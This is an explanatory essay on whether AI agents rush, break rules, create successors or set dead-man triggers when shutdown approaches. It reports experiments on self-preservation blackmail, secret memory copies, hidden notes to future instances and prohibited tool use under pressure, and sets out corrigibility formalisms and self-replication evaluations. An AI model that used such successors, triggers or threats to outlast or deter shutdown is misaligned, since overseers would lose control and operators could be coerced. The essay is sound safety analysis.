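The mildest effect is that models write less when a user sounds hurried. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), researchers asked models the same questions in normal and urgent wording. Urgent wording reduced the number of tokens by an average of 10.6 per cent on easy science questions, 8.4 per cent on school mathematics and 5.5 per cent on graduate-level science. The models were only answering questions, so these results don't show whether they would hurry irreversible actions.

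Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested agents with tools in three adapted test environments and a new medical scenario, measuring what fraction of the applicable rules each agent followed. In the high-pressure versions, the task conflicted with a rule. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, and found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent refused in the same situation.

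Under high pressure, rule-following fell from 0.711 to 0.545 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.692 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o reached its goal more often under pressure, in 69.0 per cent of runs compared with 60.9 per cent, though Jiang and Tang counted a goal as reached even when the agent broke a rule to reach it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its goal less often under pressure, even though it also followed the rules less.

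These numbers don't isolate the effect of a deadline, because the high-pressure tasks also made the rules an obstacle to the goal. Jiang and Tang hid urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the agent that makes plans. This reduced the fall in rule-following from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. Most of GPT-4o's decline therefore seems to have had some other cause.

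*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment with a similar difficulty, gave twelve models a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it, one safe and one that the instructions explicitly prohibited. The safe tool always returned an error, and the models then received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. In the time-pressure version, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, but the messages also described worse consequences of delay and more frequent monitoring. Other versions used pressures such as financial losses or the threat of replacing the agent.

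The models used the prohibited tool in an average of 18.6 per cent of scenarios without pressure messages and 46.9 per cent with them, across all six kinds of pressure. The differences between models were large. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2 to 10.5 per cent, and GPT-4o from 4.7 to 46.1. Part of the increase may come from repetition, because a model under pressure had up to thirteen rounds to use the tool, and a single use counted. But the messages themselves clearly affected some models, since more than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's prohibited calls came immediately after one.

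Developers have described behavior closer to an agent reacting to its own approaching end. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and a long job can fill it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its window was nearly full, even when there was plenty of room. It consistently underestimated the room it had left. Cognition's most effective remedy was to give the model a window of a million tokens but let it use only 200,000, after which it behaved normally.

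This is one developer's anecdote, with no figures for how often the shortcuts occurred. The remedy changed the apparent limit but left the usable space at 200,000 tokens, which suggests the model was responding to where it expected the end to be. Some of its behavior fits the hazard-rate model, in which an agent skips checks to finish in time. Abandoning a task with room to spare doesn't fit, because an agent that valued completion would have used the room. A learned habit of wrapping up near a limit would explain both behaviors.

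An engineer at Anthropic described the same tendency, which developers call "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier conversation so that Sonnet 4.5 could continue was not enough to stop it, and the engineer had to start fresh agents with handover notes. The later Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency, which shows that it is not a fixed feature of language-model agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses it as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date.

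### Hurrying because the user wants it

Much of this behaviour has an innocent explanation. People who mention a deadline usually want the agent to work faster. If a report is due at five, a perfect version at six may be useless, so a good assistant will drop the least important checks to deliver something in time. Users who ask urgent questions probably want shorter answers.

Developers may also unintentionally reward haste. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that in WebArena, a common test of web-browsing agents, an agent that spends extra steps on verification may exceed the step limit and get no credit. This is the model's known-deadline case, with an unfinished plan worth nothing. An agent that does well on such tests may have learned to skip verification when few steps remain, whatever it expects to happen after the run.

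Whether an agent should hurry depends on why its time is limited. If the engineer needs the migration finished by five because the old server's lease runs out, deleting the data at half past four may be right. If she plans to stop the agent at five because she doubts the migration is a good idea, the same deletion takes the decision away from her. An agent trying to help should hurry in the first case and leave the old data alone in the second. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent the same time limit for each reason and varying whether the deletion can be undone. The experiments above varied urgency, budgets and pressure, but did not include this comparison.

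The innocent explanation is also weaker when the person in a hurry didn't set the rules. The traveller who had to be in Tokyo by nine presumably wanted the flight, but whoever banned air travel did not.

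## Successors that carry on the work

An agent that creates a successor can leave decisive steps for after its own shutdown, while one that only front-loads its work has to take them before it stops. Suppose the migration agent starts a helper that copies records from another of the company's machines. At six the engineer presses Stop and the harness ends the first agent's run, but the migration continues because the helper keeps copying.

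### Why an obedient agent may build a disobedient helper

Soares and colleagues require that an agent's subagents also obey shutdown commands. This doesn't follow from their other requirements, because an agent can leave the shutdown button alone and shut down whenever it is told to, yet have a goal that doesn't cover how its subagents respond to the same command.

An agent that wants a task completed even has a reason to prefer a helper that ignores the order. In the earlier example, where the agent couldn't resist a halt, building a successor gave it an expected value of 54, compared with 10 for doing nothing. That assumed that nobody would stop the successor. Suppose instead that the successor obeys stop orders, and that the engineer, once she has stopped the agent, also stops the successor with probability p before it does anything useful. Building it is then worth

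0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × 60 − 10 = 54 × (1 − p)

If p is 0.5, this comes to 27 points, which is the most the agent would give up to make the successor ignore the engineer. If p is above about 0.81, an obedient successor isn't worth building. An agent that took the engineer's order as evidence against finishing the job would value the successor's disobedience less. Helpers can also keep running after a stop order without any such motive, because nobody connected them to the Stop button.

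### Obeying the order and failing to shut down

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, built a causal model that can represent an agent with a helper like this. It has five main variables, linked in a chain:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

- D1 is the agent's first decision, such as whether to start a helper and of what kind.
- H is the human's instruction, with H = 0 for a request to shut down.
- D2 is the agent's second decision, such as whether to end its own run.
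- S is the shutdown event. S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down.
- U is the human's utility, or how well things turn out for her.

Because D2 and S are separate, an agent that created an unstoppable helper at its first decision, D1, can choose to stop at its second, D2, and still fail to bring about shutdown (S = 0). Carey and Everitt also allow the instruction to cause shutdown directly, as when somebody pulls the plug on a robot. A harness that ends the run itself works in much the same way. It removes the agent's second decision, so whether everything stops depends on what the agent did at D1.

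They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

| Condition | Definition | How the migration agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The probability of S = 0, given do(H = 0), is 1: a request to shut down always stops the agent and its subagents | It starts a helper that keeps copying after the engineer presses Stop |
| Vigilance | The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given her information, stopping has a higher expected utility than continuing | It records failed checks as passed, so the engineer lets a bad migration continue |
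| Caution | The expected value of U, if everything shuts down, is at least 0 | It switches the company's applications to the half-filled new server, so stopping midway would leave customers without their records |

The notation do(H = 0) means that we imagine setting the instruction to "shut down", whatever the human would have said. A helper that ignores stop orders therefore breaks the obedience condition even if the engineer never wants to stop it. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version of this condition, which requires shutdown only in situations that actually arise.

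A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, and one who always asks for it is vigilant by definition. But the agent can't satisfy the vigilance condition by hiding its actions from her. Carey and Everitt calculate the expected utilities from what the agent actually does, so an agent that conceals a harmful helper has not ensured vigilance, even if the human sees nothing wrong.

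A shutdown-instructable agent provably gives the human non-negative expected utility. If continuing would be worse for her than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. She therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and the caution condition guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

For example, suppose the migration is equally likely to go well, which is worth 10 to the company, or to corrupt its records, which is worth −30. The engineer can tell which is happening, and stopping is worth 1 in either case. If the agent and its helper both obey her, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If the helper carries on regardless, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10, even though the agent itself stops when she asks.

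The caution condition prevents a different problem. If the agent makes stopping worth −50, a sensible engineer will let it continue even while it corrupts her records. The agent is still obedient, because she never orders it to stop, but the expected utility is again −10. Carey and Everitt describe this as an agent making itself indispensable. A successor can create the same problem if the company comes to depend on it.

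Carey and Everitt acknowledge that these conditions are demanding. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could build an agent to maximise it, and instructions would matter much less. Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but it requires the agent to understand what shutdown is.

The model doesn't specify whether a scheduled script counts as a subagent, so whoever applies the model has to decide. Carey and Everitt say that, ideally, a system that shuts down should stop influencing the world and hand back control responsibly. By that standard, the midnight deletion job counts against the migration agent as much as a helper would.

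### Making the agent plan for the order

Carey and Everitt also use their model to compare two ways of designing an agent that has no incentive to influence the order. Only one of the two designs discourages unstoppable helpers.

The older method, utility indifference, compensates the agent when an order to shut down arrives, so that it loses nothing by being stopped. As a side effect, the agent makes its first decision as if the order will never come. Suppose the agent can build either a helper that checks for stop orders or a slightly faster one that ignores them, and its task is worth 95 with the first and 100 with the second. An indifferent agent builds the second, because being able to stop the helper matters only if an order comes. If one does come, the agent may be entirely willing to shut everything down but unable to stop the helper.

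Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, makes the agent prepare for both possibilities. The agent adds up two scores. The first is how well it does at its task if we set the instruction to "continue", and the second is how well it shuts down if we set the instruction to "shut down". Setting the instruction in both cases removes any benefit from influencing it. If the penalty for leaving anything running is k, the two helpers compare as follows:

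| Helper | Task score | Shutdown score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys stop orders | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Ignores stop orders | 100 | −k | 100 − k |

With any penalty above 5, the agent builds the obedient helper. Carey and Everitt prove that a large enough penalty produces a shutdown-instructable agent if an obedient course of action exists and the agent's plans also satisfy vigilance and caution. The second assumption is strong, because causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed. The penalty also works only if the designers' measure of shutdown covers the helper.

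### Holtman's and Nayebi's guarantees

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) claims to meet the requirement about subagents differently, with a safety layer for any agent that maximises utility. In his example, an agent runs a factory that can make ten cars per step. Each petrol car gives it 2 units of utility until the public presses a button to end petrol car production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always gives it 1. The agent can therefore get 20 units per step before the press and 10 after it. It can also make only nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. Lobbying loses it 2 units, but every step of delay gains it 10.

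If electric cars earned 2 after the press, the agent would gain nothing from a delay and would stop lobbying. If they earned more than 2, it would lobby for an earlier press. Holtman's safety layer makes the agent calculate the balancing amount at the moment of the press, so nobody has to guess it in advance. He states that the resulting agents meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, including the one about subagents, and that they have an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer.

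Other researchers don't accept that this kind of design solves the problem. Carey and Everitt, who list Holtman's work among the utility-indifference proposals, write that no algorithm so far meets all of the criteria and that indifferent agents need not avoid creating subagents that resist correction. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, objects that Holtman's agents act as if they were certain they won't be shut down, and so have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown order. Holtman claims to have solved the closely related problem of getting the agent to preserve the utility function that makes it corrigible.

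Even if Holtman is right, his proofs cover only "non-hostile" universes, which contain no forces strong enough to break the safety features. He also reports that his later work includes an agent that provably meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than we would like. The requirement for subagents is only that they obey shutdown commands, so a subagent that nobody knows about can meet it.

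Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent five utility functions instead of one, weighted in strict order: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of progress on the task can make up for a failure to defer. One theorem covers agents that act over many steps and spawn other agents. It puts an upper limit on the probability of breaking any of the safety properties, even when training has instilled the five functions only approximately.

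Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. However, an efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps. Similarly, an engineer who discovers an unfamiliar successor can't count on proving that it will always obey her, but she may be able to establish that it will for a limited time.

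### The argument from copying

Thornley gives an informal reason to worry less about successors. An agent might create other agents simply because they help it finish its task sooner. The easiest way to do that is to copy itself, which only requires duplicating the model's parameters, a long list of numbers. An exact copy of an agent that accepts shutdown will also accept shutdown.

Making an equally capable agent that resists shutdown would be much harder. Without damaging its other abilities, the original would have to change the parameters that make it accept shutdown, probably by setting up a training process. It would then have an alignment problem of its own, because the new agent might not do what the original wants. Thornley adds that people could more easily watch for this kind of project, and train agents not to attempt it, than guard against every way of resisting shutdown.

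Thornley makes this argument about agents trained to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, but it would apply to any agent whose willingness to stop is stored in its parameters. In an online comment, he concedes that this lack of preference alone doesn't guarantee anything about subagents. The agent would create them if doing so looked worthwhile no matter when the shutdown came. But he expects it to create them openly, because hiding them would use up resources, which an agent of this kind won't give up to make an early shutdown less likely.

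The argument is persuasive about exact copies, but even a copy that is willing to stop will do so only if somebody knows it exists and tells it to. Suppose the migration agent starts several copies and the engineer has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The probability that she stops them all is 0.73 with three copies and 0.35 with ten. With ten, at least one copy will therefore usually keep working, even though every copy is as obedient as the original.

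An agent with no reason to hide its copies may also have no reason to report them, since reporting takes some effort. It may also have a reason to hide them that is unrelated to its own shutdown. For example, if the engineer would remove a surplus helper but let the migration continue, an agent that wants the help has a reason to keep the helper secret.

Finding a successor may not be enough to stop it either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share and those with no central authority. Only in the first kind can one organisation act on the whole system by itself. If the migration agent has handed part of the job to a supplier's agent, the engineer may have to ask the supplier to stop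 that agent. Among the failures that concern them, Reid and colleagues include populations of agents that replicate.

The other half of Thornley's argument, that disobedient successors are hard to make, assumes that the agent has to make them by altering a copy of itself. A tool-using agent can more easily hand the work to another developer's model, which may respond differently to a stop order, or to a simple script, which won't respond to one unless someone has programmed it to. Neither option requires training. A script is less capable than the agent, but it can still do simple work such as copying database records.

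A "copy" of a language-model agent can include the model or only the files that define the agent's personality. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that reproduce by copying only those files. In its example, an agent's owner asks it to make a copy of itself, and overnight it sets up a second instance on a rented server. Thornley's argument may still apply if the second instance runs on the same model, but if someone connects the files to a different model, the new instance could keep the personality and lose the willingness to stop.

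### Whether subagents belong in the definition

In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson (2024) accepts that a corrigible agent could do terrible damage by creating another agent that nobody can correct, but questions whether this is a failure of corrigibility. Hudson compares it to starting a nuclear war or steering an asteroid into the Earth, which we also want an agent to avoid because the results are disastrous and irreversible. Designers can express that directly by giving the agent a goal that favours low-impact, reversible outcomes. Hudson argues that the only part of corrigibility they can't express by ranking outcomes is the agent's lack of resistance to being shut down or modified. Hudson would therefore limit the term to that lack of resistance, so that researchers can work on it and on low-impact goals in parallel, as two simpler problems.

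Thornley expects disobedient successors to be rare and easy to notice, whereas Hudson relies on another part of the agent's goal to prevent them. Hudson's approach suits the catastrophes in the comparison better than the migration. A helper that keeps copying records defeats the engineer's order, but its impact is small and easy to reverse once someone finds the helper, so a goal that favours low-impact, reversible outcomes might not rule it out. Hudson also acknowledges that nobody has a ready method for making agents prefer such outcomes.

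*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid proper updates to the goal or proper shutdown. An agent that starts a helper has avoided shutdown if the engineer meant to stop the migration, but not if she meant to stop only that one run.

### Whether current systems can create successors

Tool-using agents often create successors in the ordinary sense, because many harnesses let them start helper agents. Researchers have mostly tested whether an agent could establish copies of itself outside its developer's control, which is much more difficult.

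The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *RepliBench* in 2025 to measure models' ability to self-replicate. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's parameters, starting copies on other computers, and keeping them running. The institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks.

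These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has about a 52 per cent chance of solving a task within ten tries. The scores therefore apply to an agent that can keep trying after it fails, which an agent trying to escape notice may not be able to do. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

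In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from about 5 per cent for models from 2023 to 60 per cent for models from 2025. It still considered an attempt unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. Developers have released stronger models since, so the failures recorded in 2025 are weak evidence of what current models can't do.

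Both sets of results measure ability. The institute tested whether models could do tasks that form parts of self-replication, which doesn't show whether a model would choose to replicate while doing something else. It also tested the parts separately, and an agent that can do each one may not manage them all in a row.

The difficulty of self-replication provides little reassurance about the migration agent, because its helper runs on the company's own machines, with permission the agent already has, and calls a model that somebody else hosts. The agent doesn't need to steal a model's parameters, rent a computer or pass an identity check. A model could fail every task in *RepliBench* and still leave a helper that finishes the migration.

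There is some evidence that a model has tried to influence its successors without being instructed to create any. In May 2025, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4, including an assessment of an early snapshot of the model by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found that the snapshot sometimes left hidden notes for future instances of itself in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. The snapshot also tried to write self-spreading programs and forge legal documents. Apollo thought all these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic against releasing that snapshot.

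The snapshot didn't have to build a successor, because people constantly start new instances of a model, and a note that reached one of them could give it the earlier instance's aims. This makes the finding more relevant to the migration agent than most self-replication results, although the snapshot's notes come from a few artificial scenarios. Anthropic pointed out that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal no matter what, and that none used instructions like those an ordinary assistant would receive.

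Anthropic attributed the results largely to a fault in the snapshot, which was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation, and reported having mitigated that fault in later versions. If this explanation is right, the notes are better evidence of obedience to a bad instruction than of a goal the model had acquired by itself. The explanation also weakens the argument from copying, because if instructions can change a model's behaviour this much, an agent may be able to turn an exact copy of itself into a less obedient successor by giving it different instructions.

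## Triggers set to act when the agent stops

A dead-man trigger acts only after the agent stops or fails to send an expected signal, whereas a helper agent copies records whether or not the engineer stops the agent that started it. The name comes from the railways, where a driver has to keep a handle or pedal pressed and the brakes come on if he releases it.

### Continuing the work or threatening the operator

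The migration agent could set up a helper that stays idle until the agent stops responding, which triggers the helper to take over the copying. Engineers call this arrangement failover. The idle helper is worth about as much to the agent as the successor in the earlier example, and it doesn't interfere while the agent is still copying.

The agent could also use a trigger as a threat. It could set the company's customer records to be deleted if it stops, and tell the engineer. Deleting the records wouldn't help with the migration, so the agent benefits only if the engineer decides to leave it running.

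Unlike the idle helper, which only outlasts a shutdown, the threat is meant to prevent one, so an agent that makes it fails Thornley's second requirement, that the agent not try to prevent the pressing of the button. The threat is also an exception to the rule that an agent has no reason to leave lasting effects unless it values something after shutdown. An agent that earns points only while running gains nothing from an idle helper, but it can gain from the threat, because an engineer who is afraid to stop it may leave it running.

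| | Continuing the work | Threatening the operator |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent gains | Progress on its goal after the halt | A lower chance of a halt |
| Goals that give a reason for it | Those that count what happens after the halt | Any goal that the agent serves better by running for longer |
| Does the operator have to know? | No, and the agent may do better if she doesn't | Yes |
| If all goes to plan | The trigger fires after the halt | The trigger never fires |

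### When a threat deters

Suppose the migration agent is faulty, and halting it is worth 30 to the engineer compared with letting it run. The agent tells her that it has set a trigger that will cost the company 50 if it stops. If she thinks the trigger is real with probability p, halting is worth

30 − 50p

and leaving the agent alone is worth 0. She halts it if p is below 0.6 and leaves it alone if p is above 0.6. At 0.2, halting gains her 20 points, and at 0.9 it loses her 15.

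If the agent keeps the trigger secret, the engineer has no reason to hesitate. She halts the agent, the company loses 50, and the agent has spent effort on a trigger that did not protect it. An agent therefore has a reason to set a secret trigger only if the effect itself serves its goal, as with the idle helper.

The engineer also has to believe the threat. If she believes a bluff, it works as well as a real trigger. But if bluffing takes no effort and carries no risk, any agent that wants to keep running can do it, so she has little reason to believe such threats. The agent may then need to offer proof, which could help her find the trigger and disarm it.

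If p is her probability that the trigger is real and d is her chance of disarming it before the halt, halting is worth 30 − 50p(1 − d). Suppose the agent's word alone makes her 70 per cent sure that the trigger is real, and she has no idea where to look for it. Halting is worth −5, so she holds back. If the agent proves that the trigger exists, but the proof gives her an even chance of disarming it, halting is worth 5 and she goes ahead. Even when she is certain that the trigger is real, any chance above 0.4 of disarming it makes halting worthwhile.

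She can also limit the damage. If a backup beyond the agent's reach cuts the loss from 50 to 10, stopping the agent brings a net gain of at least 20, however likely she thinks the trigger is to fire. The threat also fails if the fault is serious enough. If stopping the agent is worth 60, she stops it even if she is sure that the trigger will fire.

A trigger that continues the agent's work can also discourage a person from stopping the agent, if she knows about the trigger. When a helper will take over, stopping the agent achieves little, so she doesn't gain the 30 points she otherwise would have. She has to stop the helper as well.

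### Commitment

Once the agent has stopped, deleting the records gains it nothing. If it had to decide at that point whether to carry out the threat, the engineer would have good reason to doubt that it would. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that one side in a conflict can gain by giving up its freedom to back down, provided the other side knows that it has done so. An automatic trigger removes the agent's freedom to back down, because it leaves no later decision for the engineer to influence.

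The company can commit itself too. If it always halts faulty agents whatever they threaten, an agent that predicts this has nothing to gain from a threat. Under this policy, the company loses 20 points when a certain trigger turns out to be real, but it gains 30 each time it halts a faulty agent that would otherwise have deterred it. The policy works only on agents that take it into account, so it might not affect a language model that threatens people because it was trained on many stories in which AIs do so.

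*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Automation made the threat of retaliation credible, but it left little chance to override the system once it was triggered.

An agent's trigger can also go off by accident, because agents go quiet for many harmless reasons, such as a crash or a network fault. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this happens during the migration, the company's expected loss from the trigger is 5 points, even if the engineer never presses Stop.

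*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a more direct form of resistance, in which a robot can disable the off switch that a human could use to stop it. A robot that takes its goal for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot has a reason to keep the switch working if it is uncertain how good the outcome will be and treats the human's choices as evidence of how good it will be.

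The same reasoning gives the agent a reason not to make threats. Without a trigger, the engineer halts the agent whenever she expects this to do any good, so if she leaves it running, the migration is probably going well. If she is certain that halting the agent will set off a trigger that does 50 points of damage, she also leaves it running when halting it would otherwise save the company 30 or 40 points. The agent then learns much less about the migration from her decision to leave it running.

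### Tests that end at the halt

Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that their next request for a problem would run a shutdown script instead. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more questions. Under this measure, a model that had set up an idle helper and then let the script run would have counted as compliant.

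An agent that sets up a helper to act when it stops does nothing else differently before the halt, and the setup may look like any other command in a long job. A threat is easier to catch because it works only if the operator hears about it. But the agent need not mention it until it expects a halt, so a test in which no halt seems likely could miss it too.

In *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, Homeland Security Newswire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost access to all systems and stopped all activity. This should reveal a trigger that fires during the drill, but not one that fires afterwards.

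Inspectors who find a trigger may not be able to tell why it is there. Many computer systems include a watchdog, a program that restarts another program that has stopped responding. If the engineer finds that the migration job restarts automatically, the agent may have set it up that way so the job would survive her shutdown order or a crash, or a colleague may have chosen the setting years ago.

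It helps to know who set up the restart, whether anyone asked for it, and whether a deliberate stop also turns it off. A program that responds to the engineer's stop order as if it were a crash will restart the agent against that order, even if the program's author was only careless. A stop procedure therefore has to avoid setting off further activity.

### Models that threatened an executive

The nearest experimental evidence on threats comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of sixteen models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to promote American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was abandoning this aim, and that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to replace Alex that day with a model that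 shared the company's new aims. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an affair.

Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail would look like the only way to prevent the replacement. In the emails, for example, colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, and the chief executive was out of reach. In a second version, the models had no assigned goal, and the emails said that the new model would have the same priorities as Alex. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which selected models resorted to blackmail.

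| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

When there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

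In the second version, the company in effect gives Alex a successor without Alex having to arrange one. An agent that only wanted its work to continue should accept this, and the results for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fit that prediction. Opus 4 and the two Gemini models still threatened Johnson in most runs. Some models wrote that they could not verify the new model's priorities, and others wrote that self-preservation was critical. However, the second version also removed the assigned goal, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

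Telling models not to blackmail helped only partly. When the instructions prohibited using personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4's blackmail rate in the main version fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was being evaluated. This makes it harder to dismiss the threats as play-acting, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

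Anthropic acknowledges that the scenario was contrived. Its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. They also gave the models few alternatives and put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged them to use all of those facts. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

### Why the models made threats

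Some models wrote about their own survival before threatening Johnson, but that doesn't show that a concern for survival caused the threat. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* with four open-weight models. They took written reasoning that had led to blackmail, removed a sentence, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

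This is good evidence that the statements themselves had little effect in those models, but weaker evidence that the approaching replacement didn't matter, because a model can respond to something without mentioning it. In another of their experiments, a hint about the answer to a question influenced a model's reasoning even when the model never mentioned the hint.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that researchers at Google DeepMind attributed scheming for self-preservation to the wording of the prompts. They found that it almost disappeared when the prompts didn't stress the importance of achieving the goal, and that companies' real prompts rarely stress this. Their explanation fits GPT-4.1 well, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 86 per cent of the runs in which it had no assigned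 goal.

The way a prompt describes the relationship between the model and its users can also affect how often the model responds coercively. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, changed only this description and reduced coercive responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.5 to 19.0 per cent. The other three models made too few threats for a useful comparison. Hryszko also cites a 2025 experiment by Gomez in which giving ten models an independently run channel for raising concerns cut blackmail from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent. This suggests that many models use threats mainly when they have no other way to object.

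### Results on newer models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail by Anthropic's models mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations without tools. It suggests that, in an unfamiliar situation, the models treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

Anthropic says in a shorter post, also called *Teaching Claude why*, that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on this evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic had trained the model on similar scenarios. The same training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations unlike that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

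Sonnet 4.5's low rate may also depend on the model recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated.

### A spoken threat and an automatic one

Opus 4 warned the executive that "all relevant parties" would receive evidence of the affair if he went ahead. The message reads like a description of a dead-man trigger, but a wiped agent can't send email, and Anthropic reports no arrangement for anything else to send the evidence. The executive could have wiped the agent as soon as he read the message, so in the game above, the threat would be real only if the agent managed to send the evidence first. Acting quickly wouldn't protect him from an automatic trigger, because stopping the agent sets it off.

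A threat is also easier to make and to detect than a trigger. The models only had to write one email, and the experimenters could count threats by reading what the models wrote. To set a trigger, a model would have to plan for its own shutdown and leave behind something that would work after the model stopped. The blackmail rates therefore show how readily these models pressured the person about to replace them, but not whether they would build a trigger.

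There is no well-known documented case of an AI agent setting a dead-man trigger unprompted. One could be recorded in the long system cards and incident reports that developers publish. A test that ended when the agent stopped would also have missed any trigger that nobody had disclosed.

Lynch and colleagues describe a real case of coercion. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent attacked immediately, without waiting to see what he did next, and it was not trying to prevent itself from being stopped.

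They also ran a simulation in which an operator asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to finish up before shutting down. The model had instructions to comply gracefully, but it copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it took down the visible request and made a secret copy. Those files could help someone start a successor, but they would do nothing by themselves when the agent stopped.

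## How work outlasts tool-using agents in practice

An agent's work can outlast it even if the agent never planned for that, because a Stop button controls only part of what the agent has started. This can happen without the kind of provocation that researchers designed into Anthropic's blackmail tests.

### What a halt reaches

Suppose the engineer presses Stop at six in the evening. By then, the migration agent has a copy command running, a helper agent transferring old orders, and a deletion scheduled for midnight. It has also saved a file of notes and redirected one of the company's applications to the new server.

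| What the agent used or changed | What the halt does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The harness sends it no more requests | The model itself, which goes on serving its developer's other customers |
| The harness | The run ends | A record of unfinished work that makes the harness resume the run when it restarts |
| Running tools | They end if the harness kills their processes | The copy command |
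| Delegated agents | They end if the harness keeps track of them and can reach them | The helper, if it runs under a different harness |
| Scheduled jobs | Nothing, unless someone cancels them too | The midnight deletion |
| Saved memory | Nothing | The notes, which a later run may read and act on |
| Changes to other systems | Nothing | The redirected application, and any messages the agent has sent |

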